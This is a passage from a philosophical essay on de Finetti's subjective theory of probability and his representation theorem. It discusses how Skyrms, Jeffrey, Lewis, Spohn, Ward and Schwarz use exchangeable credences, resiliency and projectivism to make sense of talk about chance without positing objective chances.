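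Passages like this have earned de Finetti a reputation for permissiveness. Berkovitz quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who complained that Bayesians seemed to be measuring "merely psychological tendencies", of no use to science. He also cites Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who report that physicists and forensic scientists, among others, suspect subjectivists of thinking that anything goes.

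Berkovitz thinks the critics confuse what probabilities are with how people should arrive at them. He reads de Finetti as an instrumentalist who saw probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty, which people should make as useful as they can. In *Theory of Probability*, his two-volume treatise of the 1970s, de Finetti urged readers to think about every aspect of a problem, compare it with others, and look for the reasons behind other people's judgments. He warned them against picking just any number on the grounds that the choice is subjective, and against leaving the choice to a standard procedure. He wrote elsewhere that reason is a pole that may keep the plant of intuition from growing crooked but can't replace the plant.

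Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, makes a similar distinction. De Finetti rejected objectivism, the idea that probability is a feature of the external world, but he wanted objectivity. For Dawid, objectivity means that a person's description of the world should take full account of what they know.

This answers the charge that de Finetti didn't care how people form their credences, but it gives no sense in which the numerologist's credences are wrong. Berkovitz himself reports that de Finetti held coherence to be the only universal requirement on probabilities, so a numerologist who thinks carefully and stays coherent has broken no universal rule. De Finetti could predict that the numerologist would incur heavy penalties, but on his view that prediction is just another credence.

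The same gap appears in ordinary talk about mistakes. A reader commenting on *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a 2025 online essay defending de Finetti's approach, points out that people say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", and blame wishful thinking. The reader objects that if probability is just degree of belief, this means "my degree of belief was low, but it was actually high", which is a contradiction. De Finetti did think that people could revise opinions they had formed carelessly, as well as update on new evidence, and he said that there is nothing of which one cannot repent. So he can say that the speaker now rejects an earlier opinion, but he can't agree that the earlier number was false. Quasi-realists, who also do without chances, want to let people say that it was false.

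### From "not needed" to "does not exist"

In the preface to the 1974 English edition of *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reproduces with comments, de Finetti put his thesis in capital letters: "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST." He classed belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. He also said that the thesis didn't depend on any particular philosophical position, whereas in 1931 he had presented it as part of a general relativism on which we invent even the external world.

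To show that philosophical disputes make no difference, de Finetti imagined having to forecast the digits in a table of numbers. They might be random, or they might be the 2,001st to 3,000th decimals of π, but somebody who can't tell which will have the same credences about them either way. The example shows that people can have sensible credences without deciding whether there are chances, but it gives no reason to think that a random process has no chances.

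De Finetti was conciliatory about the older theories of probability. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reports that in his preface he described the classical, logical and frequency definitions as useless in themselves but good as aids for a subjectivist, who can still count symmetrical cases or look up frequencies to help form an opinion. He called the representation theorem a bridge between the new approach and the old.

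His present-day defenders mostly stress how much the theorem preserves. The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms say, in a passage from *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2018) quoted on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, that people who don't believe in chance may still use Bayes' mathematics if their credences are exchangeable. They call the result "philosophically sensational". The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who wrote the blog post, is unmoved because, as a Bayesian, he never worried about whether chances exist. He seems right that the theorem matters most to people who want to give up chances but fear losing statistics.

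*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* applies the idea to medicine. A doctor who says that a treatment has a 60% chance of success may have started with exchangeable credences about her patients and then seen enough results for her weights to concentrate around 0.6. She need not be describing a hidden property of the treatment. The essay concludes that without real chances "we lose nothing in predictive power".

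The title suggests something stronger, and another reader objected that an account of probability in our heads doesn't prove that there are no propensities in the world. One of the essay's three authors agreed that the theorem "doesn't rule out chances, it just shows we don't need them" for standard statistical reasoning, and added that anyone who gives some credence to a physical theory with chances built into it shouldn't rule them out. This departs further from de Finetti than it may appear, because giving credence to such a theory means treating its claims about chance as possibly true.

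The concession is correct. Suppose one coin really has a chance of 0.6 of landing heads, while for another coin, the way the thumb strikes it determines the result of every toss. If Enzo knows neither fact, he can have the same exchangeable credences about both coins, and the theorem will give the same μ for both. De Finetti therefore needs a further premise to conclude that chances do not exist.

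In 1931 the premise was about verification. But a statistician can grant that no series of tosses would prove that the chance is 0.6, and still think the claim is true or false and the tosses are evidence for or against it. De Finetti has to say that such evidence isn't enough to give the claim a meaning, and the theorem doesn't support him on that point.

The comparison with phlogiston suggests another premise, that we shouldn't believe in things we don't need. The reader who raised the point about propensities doubts that this settles much. Chances look unnecessary if we start by assuming that everything is determined, but deterministic laws look unnecessary if we start by assuming that the world is random. The premise also counts against chances only if we need them for nothing besides prediction, and many physicists think that chances explain why each radioactive isotope has a fixed half-life.

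## Skyrms and Jeffrey: chance as stable conditional belief

De Finetti's 1931 essay also contains a more sympathetic treatment of chance. Skyrms (1991), in *Stability and chance*, finds in it the outline of a theory on which possible chances are degrees of belief conditional on a description of the set-up. The right description is one that makes those degrees of belief stable. On this theory a subjectivist can say that a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, because she does not know which description fits the coin. Which description fits is a fact about the world, but the chance given each description is still her own degree of belief.

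### Belief given part of the truth

Richard Jeffrey worked out part of this idea in 1965. Lewis's simplified version of Jeffrey's construction starts with a partition, a list of propositions exactly one of which is true. Your objectified credence in A is your credence in A conditional on whichever member of the list is true.

De Finetti's urn with either one third or two thirds white balls is an example. Your credence in drawing a white ball is 1/2, but your objectified credence, relative to the two possible compositions, is either 1/3 or 2/3. You don't know which, because it depends on what is in the urn.

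Lewis pictures every way the world could be as a point on a sheet of paper, black if A is true there and white if A is false. He divides the sheet into tiny squares, one for each member of the partition, and blurs the view until each square looks grey. Every point is still black or white, but single points are no longer visible. The darker the square, the higher your credence in A given that member of the partition.

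The construction avoids the obvious mistake of holding that a person who says the chance is x simply expresses a credence of x. *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood (2006)*, a set of seminar notes, opens with this view and calls it a "really bad kind of theory". People often have credence 1/2 in heads while doubting that the chance is 1/2. Enzo is an example if we use the possible limiting frequencies as his partition. His credence in heads is 1/2, but his credence that the objectified value lies between 0.49 and 0.51 is only 2%.

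Your objectified credence depends heavily on the choice of partition. It is just your credence if the partition has only one member, and it is 0 or 1 for every proposition if the partition has a member for every possible world. The seminar notes attribute to Skyrms the suggestion that, for the chance at a given time, each member should be a complete history of the world up to that time. The notes object that somebody could know the whole history of a newly minted coin and still wonder about its chance of landing heads, which this proposal does not allow.

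Lewis's own partition avoids the problem by combining each history with a complete theory of how chances depend on history. But those theories mention chance, and Lewis thought that probably nobody could specify them without mentioning it. A subjectivist who wants to explain talk of chance without believing in chances therefore needs a partition described in other terms. If their credences are exchangeable, they can partition the possibilities by limiting frequency.

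### Resiliency

Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, introduced a way to measure stability. Choose a domain of further information that you might receive, and let Q range over the propositions in it. The resiliency of your credence in A being α, over that domain, is

1 − max |α − Cr(A | Q)|.

The resiliency of your credence is 1 minus the furthest that any information in the domain would take it from α. A credence that nothing in the domain would move has resiliency 1.

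Before any tosses, Enzo has credence 1/2 that the second toss will land heads. If the first toss lands heads, his credence rises to 2/3, and if it lands tails, his credence falls to 1/3, so its resiliency over the result of the first toss is 5/6. His credence in heads on the eleventh toss is also 1/2, but ten heads in a row would raise it to 11/12, so its resiliency over the first ten results is 7/12.

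If Enzo supposes that the limiting frequency lies between 0.69 and 0.71, his credence in heads on the next toss is 0.70. If he also supposes that the first ten tosses all land heads, it rises only to about 0.7005. Even a thousand heads in a row could not push it past 0.71, because it is an average of values of θ inside that band, and results can change only the weights. We can make the band around 0.7 as narrow as we like. Conditional on a limiting frequency of exactly 0.7, his credence in heads is 0.7 whatever the earlier tosses were, and its resiliency over their results is 1.

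Resiliency is relative to a domain of evidence. Lewis remarks that resiliency "under all evidence whatever would be extremely unreasonable", since a person who has seen the coin land should no longer have a credence of 0.7. Schwarz describes a less extreme case, in which somebody knows enough about the mechanics of a coin toss to have a highly resilient credence of 1/2 in heads. Learning the exact initial conditions of the toss would change that credence, but hardly anybody can learn them.

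### Propensities of a kind of set-up

Suppose a machine picks a coin at random from a bag before each toss. Half the coins are red and half are blue, and you are sure that the red ones land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 20%. Your credence that a toss lands heads is 0.5, but learning the colour would move it to 0.8 or 0.2, so its resiliency over colour is 0.7. Your credence that a toss *of a red coin* by this machine lands heads is 0.8. If learning the day, the room and the results of other tosses would not change that credence, you have found the right description of the set-up, and 0.8 is the propensity of that kind of set-up to produce heads.

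This is roughly how Skyrms understood propensities. According to *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood*, he held that something of kind F has a high propensity to be G only if the probability of G given F stays high when we add to F any of a wide range of further properties. Like Popper's propensities, Skyrms's belong to the whole arrangement.

The reading also helps with Humphreys's puzzle about sick patients. Suppose 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones test positive. Your credence that a sick patient tests positive is 0.9 at any clinic. Your credence that a patient who tests positive is sick is about 8% at a clinic where 1% of patients are sick, and 90% where half are. Both conditional credences obey the ordinary rules of probability, but only the credence in a positive test given sickness is resilient over the choice of clinic. So a subjectivist can say that sickness has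 a propensity to produce positive tests, but that positive tests have no propensity to come from sickness.

The seminar notes raise a good objection. A propensity of 0.7 is incompatible with a propensity of 0.701, but if a credence of 0.7 is highly resilient, 0.701 is almost as resilient. For example, after Enzo has seen 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the two values have resiliencies of about 0.9993 and 0.998 over the next ten tosses. Only perfect resiliency singles out one number. A subjectivist can either get perfect resiliency by supposing a limiting frequency or treat propensities as slightly imprecise.

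Other philosophers have used resiliency without doing away with chance. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017), in *The Double Life of Probability*, treats it as a standard that chances should meet. He considers two principles about how chances change. The first is that your present chance of reaching the centre of a labyrinth, given that it will later be 26%, should be 26%. The second is that your present chance should be the average of its possible later values, weighted by their chances. For example, if your chance at half past eleven is equally likely to be 26% or 58%, it should be 42% now. He argues that for any chance function that breaks these principles, there is another that obeys them and is more resilient when experimental conditions vary. Objectified credences obey both principles if the later partition refines the earlier one, because conditional credences average in the same way.

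### The Principal Principle as a theorem

Let Θ be the limiting frequency of heads, and let E report the results of any finite number of tosses other than the one in question. If Enzo's credences are exchangeable, then

Cr(heads | Θ = θ and E) = θ.

This is Lewis's Principal Principle with the limiting frequency in place of the chance. Lewis had to ask his readers to accept his rule as obvious, but the argument about narrow bands proves this version, and Enzo conforms to it just because his credences are coherent and exchangeable.

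Lewis also said he had no definition of admissible evidence, only examples. The theorem suggests a definition for coin tosses. Evidence is admissible for Enzo if, after learning it, he would still have exchangeable credences about the toss in question and the endless series of tosses still to come. The theorem then applies to his new credences, so the rule still holds.

The results of earlier tosses pass this test. So does the news that the coin's weight is off-centre, provided Enzo thinks this affects every toss alike. One of Lewis's examples of inadmissible evidence is a witness's report of nine heads in ten tosses, including the toss in question. Given that report, Enzo's credence in heads on that toss should be 0.9 even if he supposes that Θ is 0.7. The report fails the test because, given it, he treats those ten tosses differently from later ones.

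People who differ about μ can still agree on the probabilities conditional on each value of Θ. Carla is almost certain that the coin is fair, and Enzo is not. But conditional on a limiting frequency of 0.7, Carla's credence in any finite sequence of tosses equals Enzo's. Lewis noticed that his principle requires this sort of agreement between any two reasonable people, given the complete history and the complete theory of chance.

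However, Lewis's principle and the theorem are about different things. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) also derive a version of the principle from exchangeable credences, but they assume a law that constrains the outcomes. Enzo does not, so his principle can't be used to criticise anybody. Suppose a woman is certain that the chance of heads is 50% and has no inadmissible evidence, but still has credence 0.9 in heads. Lewis can say she is unreasonable. But if her possible chances are just her own stable conditional credences, that description of her must be wrong.

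### Why the reduction is pragmatic

Skyrms calls this a pragmatic reduction. A definition of "chance" would give us a sentence that means the same as "the chance of heads is 0.7". "The limiting frequency of heads is 0.7" does not mean the same, since believers in chance think chance and limiting frequency could differ. "My credence in heads is 0.7" does not mean the same either, as Enzo's case showed.

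A pragmatic reduction starts from how people use talk of chance. They spread their confidence over several hypotheses about a coin's bias, set their bets by the average, and revise that confidence as results come in. Skyrms claims that anyone with exchangeable credences about tosses already has everything needed to do this, so a subjectivist can make sense of the practice without finding a synonym for "chance". The mathematics supports this modest claim. The reduction would not persuade someone who says they mean more than this by "chance", but it was never meant to show that they don't mean more.

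A definition of chance would also have to be the same for everyone. But the reduction differs from person to person, because the descriptions that make someone's credence stable depend on which rearrangements of the outcomes that person regards as irrelevant.

### Two coins

Paolo is tossing a copper coin and a silver coin. The order of the copper tosses doesn't matter to him, and neither does the order of the silver ones, but he is not willing to swap a result from one coin with a result from the other. De Finetti called credences like these partially exchangeable. If Paolo's have this symmetry for any number of tosses of either coin, then his credence in a particular sequence, with h heads and t tails on the copper coin and h′ heads and t′ tails on the silver one, is

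∬ α^h (1 − α)^t β^h′ (1 − β)^t′ dμ(α, β).

Each coin now has its own unknown chance, α for copper and β for silver, and μ is a probability distribution over pairs (α, β). If μ puts all its weight on pairs with α = β, Paolo treats the two coins as if they were the same coin. If α and β are independent under μ, the results of copper tosses don't change his beliefs about the silver coin.

Most people would be somewhere between these extremes. Suppose Paolo gives half his weight to the hypothesis that the coins have the same unknown chance and half to the hypothesis that their chances are unrelated, with uniform weights over the possible chances in each case. After ten heads in a row on the copper coin, his credence in another is 11/12. His credence in heads on the silver coin, which he has not yet tossed, rises from 1/2 to 17/24, or about 0.71. If the silver coin then lands tails ten times in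 a row, his credence that the two chances are equal drops from 50% to about 0.003%, and he almost stops using one coin to predict the other.

*The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic (2016)* reports that de Finetti regarded partial exchangeability as a form of reasoning by analogy. He did not think rationality requires exchangeability or any other symmetry, so on this view Paolo may judge for himself how alike the coins are.

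Paolo needs to condition on each coin's limiting frequency of heads rather than on the overall frequency. Suppose he tosses the coins alternately, and the limiting frequencies are 0.7 for copper and 0.4 for silver. The overall frequency then approaches 0.55. Conditional on that figure alone, his credence in heads could still change when he learned which coin was next. Conditional on both coins' frequencies, his credence is 0.7 for a toss of the copper coin and 0.4 for a toss of the silver one, and learning the results of other tosses doesn't change it.

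### Rainy days

Rainy days were one of de Finetti's examples of trials whose order matters. Marta thinks that tomorrow's weather depends on today's, but that earlier days would be irrelevant if she knew the chances. A process like this is a Markov chain. Marta doesn't know its transition chances, which are the chances of rain after a rainy day and of rain after a dry day.

Her credences are Markov exchangeable, which means she gives two sequences the same credence if they start with the same kind of day and contain the same number of each kind of transition. If R is a rainy day and D a dry one, RRDDR and RDDRR both start with R, and each has one transition from R to R, one from R to D, one from D to D and one from D to R. So she must give them the same credence. RDRDR also has three rainy days and two dry ones, but its transitions are different, so she can give it a different credence.

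Suppose Marta has a uniform μ over pairs of transition chances. She has seen 100 rainy days, 70 of them followed by rain, and 100 dry days, 20 of them followed by rain. Laplace's rule applies to each kind of day separately, so her credence in rain tomorrow is 71/102 (about 0.70) if today is rainy and 21/102 (about 0.21) if today is dry.

If the transition frequencies settle at 0.7 and 0.2, it will rain on 40% of days in the long run. But 0.4 is not a resilient credence in rain tomorrow, because Marta would change it once she saw today's weather. Her stable credences are the ones conditional on both the transition frequencies and today's weather.

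Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved the corresponding representation theorem in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*. They showed that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it has the symmetry they call partial exchangeability. A process is recurrent if, with probability 1, it returns to its starting state infinitely often.

The theorem would be false without the recurrence condition. Suppose you are certain that a light bulb will work for exactly three days and then be dead forever. Your credences are trivially Markov exchangeable, because any other ordering of a sequence of working days followed by dead days changes its first term or its transition counts. But in a Markov chain, a working bulb has the same chance a of surviving each day. The chance that it works on the first three days and is dead on the fourth, given that it starts off working, is a²(1 −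 a), which is never more than 4/27, so no average of such chances can equal your credence of 1.

A recurrent process can't get stuck in this way. If both rainy and dry days keep returning, the list of what followed each rainy day and the list of what followed each dry day both go on forever. Marta can then treat the two lists much as Paolo treats the tosses of his two coins. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, starts from a version that instead assumes stationarity, meaning that the probability of a pattern doesn't depend on when it starts.

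### Each symmetry has its own chances

A general result, the ergodic decomposition, explains what these cases have in common. For any set of rearrangements that leave your credences unchanged, certain facts about the whole series stay the same under all of them. For example, reordering a finite number of tosses cannot change the limiting frequency of heads.

Mathematicians call a probability distribution that has the symmetry "ergodic" if it gives every such fact probability 0 or 1. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science (2015)* states the definition for systems that change over time. Irene's credences are ergodic, since she is certain that the frequency will settle at 1/2, but Enzo's are not, since he gives credence 0.4 to a limit above 0.6. Under mild technical conditions, any credences with the symmetry can be written as a mixture of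 ergodic distributions in exactly one way. The ergodic distributions are the possible chance hypotheses for someone whose credences have that symmetry, and the weights in the mixture are that person's credences in those hypotheses.

| What leaves the credences unchanged | Possible chance hypotheses | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Any reordering of the tosses | i.i.d. tosses | One chance of heads |
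| Reordering within each coin's tosses | Independent tosses, i.i.d. for each coin | A chance of heads for each coin |
| Changes that keep the first term and the transition counts, in a recurrent process | Markov chains | The transition chances |
| Shifting the whole series in time | Ergodic stationary processes | The whole pattern of dependence between trials |

Stronger symmetries allow fewer hypotheses. *Modelling*, a textbook chapter on Bayesian statistics, describes how additional symmetries lead to families such as the normal and exponential distributions. For example, if your credences about an endless series of measurement errors depend only on the sum of their squares, you must treat the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with an unknown spread.

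The decomposition also gives each of these people a version of the Principal Principle. Conditional on one of the ergodic distributions being the right one, a person's credences are the probabilities in that distribution. Belot's *That Does Not Compute* (2023) shows that, on one attractive version of the best-system account, nobody with computable initial credences can satisfy the Principal Principle. An abstract for a 2025 talk at Oxford's Jowett Society uses the version from the decomposition to answer this problem. According to the abstract, people with computable credences automatically satisfy a version of the principle on de Finetti's conception of chance.

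This is an advantage if we want a theory of chance for beings with limited powers of calculation. But the believer's symmetries help to determine what the chances can be, so it is less surprising that the believer's credences fit the chances. The abstract recommends "a healthy dose of subjectivism" to defenders of the best-system account, who may reasonably ask how much of their account they could keep if they accepted it.

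### Can anyone learn the limiting frequency?

Nobody could settle a bet on either a coin's chance of heads or its limiting frequency of heads, so Skyrms can seem to have only replaced one unobservable quantity with another.

Enzo's credence that the limiting frequency is exactly 0.7 is zero, so we can't calculate his credences conditional on that frequency by dividing one credence by another. Lewis's solution was to allow infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

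Skyrms uses a standard tool of probability theory, probability conditional on a sigma-algebra, which here is a collection of propositions about the limiting frequency θ. We assign a credence in heads conditional on every value of θ at once, and require the average of these credences over any interval to equal the credence in heads given that the limit lies in that interval. Enzo's credence in heads given a limit between 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.65, which is the average of θ over that interval. Setting his credence in heads given θ equal to θ meets the requirement for every interval. An assignment that differed only at θ = 0.7 would also meet it, so his credence must equal θ for all values except perhaps a set with total weight zero.

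On this approach, Enzo's conditional credences describe how his present opinions fit together. He can have them even if he could never learn the limiting frequency, and they affect what he expects after three tosses or three hundred. This seems a fair answer to the question about learning, but it doesn't meet de Finetti's stricter demand that somebody be able to verify any event that has a probability.

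Jeffrey's answer stays closer to what people can observe. His original construction used a sequence of partitions, which Lewis left out for simplicity. For a coin, the first partition could list the possible results of one toss, the second the possible results of two, and so on. Someone can learn which member of each partition is true, and the objectified credence is the value their credences approach as the partitions get finer. If 70% of the tosses land heads at each stage, Enzo's credences develop as follows:

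| Tosses seen | Credence in heads on a later toss | Resiliency over the next ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.697 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.6996 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.69996 | 0.9993 |

His credence never becomes perfectly resilient, but after 10,000 tosses, no result of the next ten would move it by more than 0.0007. For most purposes he can talk as if he had found out the chance. Jeffrey (2004), in *Updating on Statistics*, writes that statistical data are "a prime determinant of subjective probabilities", and calls this the truth in frequentism.

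Credence conditional on the frequency in a fixed number of tosses is not resilient, even though that frequency is simpler to use than a limit and can be counted. If Enzo learns only that exactly seven of ten tosses landed heads, his credence in heads on each of them is 0.7. If he then learns that the first toss landed heads, his credence in heads on the second falls to 6/9, because only six of the other nine tosses landed heads.

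*Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood* points out a worse problem with using actual frequencies. Given that seven of the ten tosses land heads, Enzo's credence that seven of them do is 1. We would then have to say that the coin had been certain to land heads exactly seven times, even though a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads does that in only about 27% of runs of ten.

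## Projectivists: speaking of chance as real without positing it

On Skyrms's account, Enzo has something that works like a credence about the coin's chance of heads. But people also assert that a coin is biased, and use that claim in longer sentences such as "if the coin is biased, the casino cheated". They call the claim true or false, and think it could be true even if nobody believed it. Even *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, which defends de Finetti, grants that a fair die seems to have a one in six probability of landing on 2 whatever anyone thinks. A strict follower of de Finetti can't talk this way. Schwarz points out that they wouldn't even say that radium atoms have a half-life, so he thinks Diaconis and Skyrms exaggerate when they write that "nothing is lost" without objective chance.

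One possible reply, that sentences about chance express the speaker's credences and describe nothing, faces the Frege–Geach problem, which arises when those sentences are parts of longer ones. Someone can say "if the coin is biased, the casino cheated" without any confidence that the coin is biased. Yet "the coin is biased" must mean the same inside that sentence as it does alone, or nobody could infer from the two claims that the casino cheated. *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood* describes a related problem. If believing that the chance is x were just having credence x, nobody could believe that the chance is either 0.3 or 0.7 without believing one of the two.

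Projectivists think talk of chance starts from our own degrees of confidence, which we then treat as features of the world. They try to show that we can keep talking this way without making a mistake.

### Hume and Blackburn

Projectivists trace their view to David Hume, who held that the necessary connection between a cause and its effect is our habit of passing in thought from one to the other. About chance he was closer to de Finetti. He wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that chance is "nothing real in itself", only the absence of a cause, and that what ordinary people call chance is a hidden cause. His later essay *Of Probability* adds that ignorance of the real cause affects our beliefs just as chance would. If a die has one figure on four sides and another on the other two, we expect the first figure more strongly. These passages mostly deny that chance exists and explain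 why we have the expectations we do, although Schwarz credits Hume with the view that chance is a projection of belief. Hume's projectivism is clearer in what he says about causes.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn applied the idea to chance in "Opinions and Chances" (1980), reprinted in *Essays in Quasi-Realism* (1993). Quasi-realism is his project of trying to justify talking as realists do while starting only from attitudes. For Blackburn, someone who says that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads is recommending 70% as the right degree of confidence to have in heads. We criticise each other's confidence, for instance for ignoring evidence, so we already understand that someone's opinion could be better than ours. This lets us make sense of "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high". The speaker is rejecting her earlier confidence by standards she now accepts,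 and she can express that rejection by calling her earlier opinion false.

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn complains that projectivism sounds attractive as a general strategy but tends to lack detail. He and Schwarz both use de Finetti's theorem to supply it, in quite different ways.

### Spohn: running the world again

In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn (2004) describes his view as little more than a reinterpretation of de Finetti. But he starts by accepting that the past determines some events only partly, and takes an event's chance to be the degree to which the past determines it. The puzzle is what such a degree could be and why it should guide anyone's beliefs.

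Lewis held that the pattern of everything that happens fixes the chances, and Spohn thinks this conflicts with the Principal Principle. Suppose a world's whole history consists of ten coin tosses, seven of them land heads, and the theory that best summarizes this history gives heads a chance of 0.7. On that theory, ten heads in a row had a chance of about 2.8%. By the Principal Principle, your initial credence in ten heads, given that the theory is true, should therefore be 2.8%. But if all ten tosses had landed heads, a different theory would have been the best summary, and this one would have been false. So your credence in ten heads, given the theory, should be zero. Philosophers call this conflict the "big, bad bug", and Levinstein and Spencer (2024) are among those still discussing it.

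In 1994 Lewis changed the principle. If T is the complete theory of chance, P the chances according to T, and H the history so far, the new rule is

C(A | H and T) = P(A | H and T).

Before the first toss, the chance of ten heads given that the theory is true is zero, so the conflict disappears. But Lewis also said that chance is whatever fits the *original* principle. Spohn, following Frank Arntzenius and Ned Hall, replies that the probabilities conditional on T fit the original principle perfectly, so by Lewis's standard they are better candidates for the chances than P is. He concludes that Lewis should have kept the old principle and given up the claim that the facts fix the chances.

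Spohn instead imagines that we could rerun the whole world endlessly, with the same chances each time, and observe everything that happened. Our credences about these reruns should be exchangeable. He finds this more compelling than exchangeability for real coin tosses, because he has stipulated that the reruns do not differ in any relevant way. If our credences ruled out no possible chances in advance, de Finetti's theorem and the law of large numbers imply that the evidence from the reruns would, with probability 1, bring our credences into line with the chances.

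Spohn's Projection Rule uses this result to define credences about chance. Your credence that the chance of an outcome lies in a range is your credence that the reruns would bring your credence in the outcome into that range. A coin that is tossed once and then melted has no long series of actual tosses, but Enzo can still think about endless reruns of the single toss. If his μ for the reruns is uniform, his credence that the chance of heads is above 0.6 is 40%.

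The Principal Principle then follows from a rule about your own future opinions, which Bas van Fraassen called Reflection in 1984. If you suppose that your credence in rain tomorrow will be 0.8 after you read the forecast, your credence now, on that supposition, should be 0.8. The rule has exceptions, such as opinions you will form while drunk, but Spohn sees no reason to distrust the opinions you would form after observing every rerun. When you suppose that the chance of heads is 0.7, you are in effect supposing that those opinions would give heads a credence of 0.7. Lewis had written that he hadn't "the faintest notion" why our credences should follow a quantity that the facts don't fix. Spohn answers that our credences should follow what we would think if we had seen far more.

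Spohn uses the reruns only as a way of thinking about evidence. He doesn't equate chances with frequencies in the reruns, because even an endless series could mislead us, though with probability zero. Lewis, by contrast, wanted to say what in the actual world makes statements about chance true.

The difficulty is the stipulation that every rerun has the same chances as the actual world. Spohn thinks it is harmless, since we are free to imagine what we like. But someone who doesn't yet understand "chance" can't follow it. Enzo could instead imagine reruns that he regards as exchangeable with the actual world, and the mathematics would still work, but then what counts as a rerun would depend on his own credences. Spohn seems comfortable stipulating the same chances, since he writes that "we postulate chances". He has explained why someone who believes in chance should be guided by it, but he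 hasn't shown how to do without chance.

### Ward: chance claims as norms

Ward's *Projecting Chances* (2005) also blames the bug on Lewis's claim that the facts fix the chances, but it treats statements about chance as norms rather than statements of fact. Ward evaluates sentences at "factual-normative worlds", which combine a way the facts could be with norms that someone could accept, and adds rules about which facts and norms a rational person can accept together.

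This gives Ward an answer to the Frege–Geach problem. "If the coin is biased, the casino cheated" rules out the combinations of norms and facts in which the norms treat the coin as biased and the casino was honest, whether or not the speaker accepts any norm about the coin. Ward also allows each law about chance to be combined with any history that we would ordinarily think compatible with it, such as a 0.7 chance of heads with ten heads in a row, so the bug does not arise.

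Briggs (2009), in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, argues that no strategy of this kind can work, because the trouble comes from Lewis's sparse picture of the world and not from his realism about chance. To illustrate, if knowing every fact always determines which norm someone should accept, then a woman who accepts 0.7 and allows for ten heads in a row is allowing for a history that would require her to reject 0.7, so the bug returns as a problem about what to believe. If the facts don't determine a norm, this problem doesn't arise, but two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about the chances.

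### Schwarz: credences about outcomes and chances together

Schwarz takes the second option. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, he begins with Skyrms's idea that μ is a credence about chance. But μ covers only statements about θ. Enzo may also have an opinion about whether the coin is biased towards heads *and* the first toss lands heads, which μ alone doesn't determine.

Schwarz therefore extends Enzo's credence function Cr, which covers only outcomes, to a function Cr* that covers pairs. Each pair consists of a sequence of outcomes and a value of θ. For a particular sequence with h heads and t tails, and any set A of values of θ,

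Cr*(sequence, and θ is in A) = ∫_A θ^h (1 − θ)^t dμ(θ).

This is the integral in de Finetti's theorem, taken over only some values of θ. With uniform weights, Enzo's credence that θ exceeds 1/2 and the first toss lands heads is the integral of θ from 1/2 to 1, which is (1 − 1/4)/2, or 3/8. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

| | First toss heads | First toss tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
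| θ above 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| θ at most 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The table also gives Enzo credences in other mixed statements. His credence that the coin is biased towards heads or the first toss lands tails is 7/8, because the statement is false only in the lower left cell. In Schwarz's own example, Enzo has credence 31/64 that the coin is biased towards heads and at least one of the first three tosses lands heads.

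We can account for the casino by letting the first member of each pair include facts about the casino as well as the tosses. Carla has 99% of her weight on θ = 1/2 and spreads the other 1% uniformly. Suppose she thinks that honest casinos use fair coins, and that the uniform weights describe a cheating casino's coin. She is then certain that if the coin is biased, the casino cheated, although her credence that it is biased is only 1%. If 70 of the next 100 tosses land heads, her credence that the coin is biased rises to about 81%, and so does her credence that the casino cheated. She could have reached the same conclusion about the casino directly from her credences about outcomes, without mentioning θ.

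With Cr*, someone can also be sure that the chance is one of two values without being sure of either. *Expressivism about Chance* (2009), a set of seminar slides that uses very similar pairs, presents this as part of its answer to the Frege–Geach problem.

Schwarz says that the original credence Cr fixes Cr*. This is right for exchangeable credences, but only because he has already decided what counts as a chance hypothesis. Irene's credences can be written as an average over a single i.i.d. distribution with θ = 1/2, or as an average over all the complete sequences of heads and tails, each treated as a hypothesis that gives every toss a chance of 0 or 1. Her betting rates fit both descriptions equally well. We prefer the first because each hypothesis in it has the same symmetry as her credences. The seminar slides use a different rule for dividing up credences, which favours simple hypotheses,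 and allow that it may sometimes be vague what a person believes about chance.

### What an assertion about chance conveys

For Schwarz, "The coin is biased towards heads" is true at some pairs and false at others, and someone who asserts it expresses a Cr* close to 1 that θ exceeds 1/2. He borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, on which an assertion is a proposal to add something to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Schwarz's only change is that people rule out pairs rather than possible worlds.

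If Enzo accepts the assertion, his credence in heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If that toss lands tails, his credence in heads on the following one falls to 2/3, but even a thousand tails in a row would leave it slightly above 1/2. The speaker has therefore given him an expectation of heads that the results of individual tosses can't overturn. This expectation is resilient in Skyrms's sense, and its resiliency is part of what people communicate when they talk about chance.

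Schwarz says this is easier for chance than for ethics, where expressivists have struggled for decades with sentences like "if lying is wrong, so is getting your brother to lie". He thinks they were wrong to start with moral language and advises them to start with credence.

### Would the chances change if our beliefs did?

The casino's customers may suspect that, on Schwarz's view, a coin's chance still depends on what people think. He asks them to consider the sentence "if we change our beliefs about chance, the chances change", counting people's beliefs among the facts.

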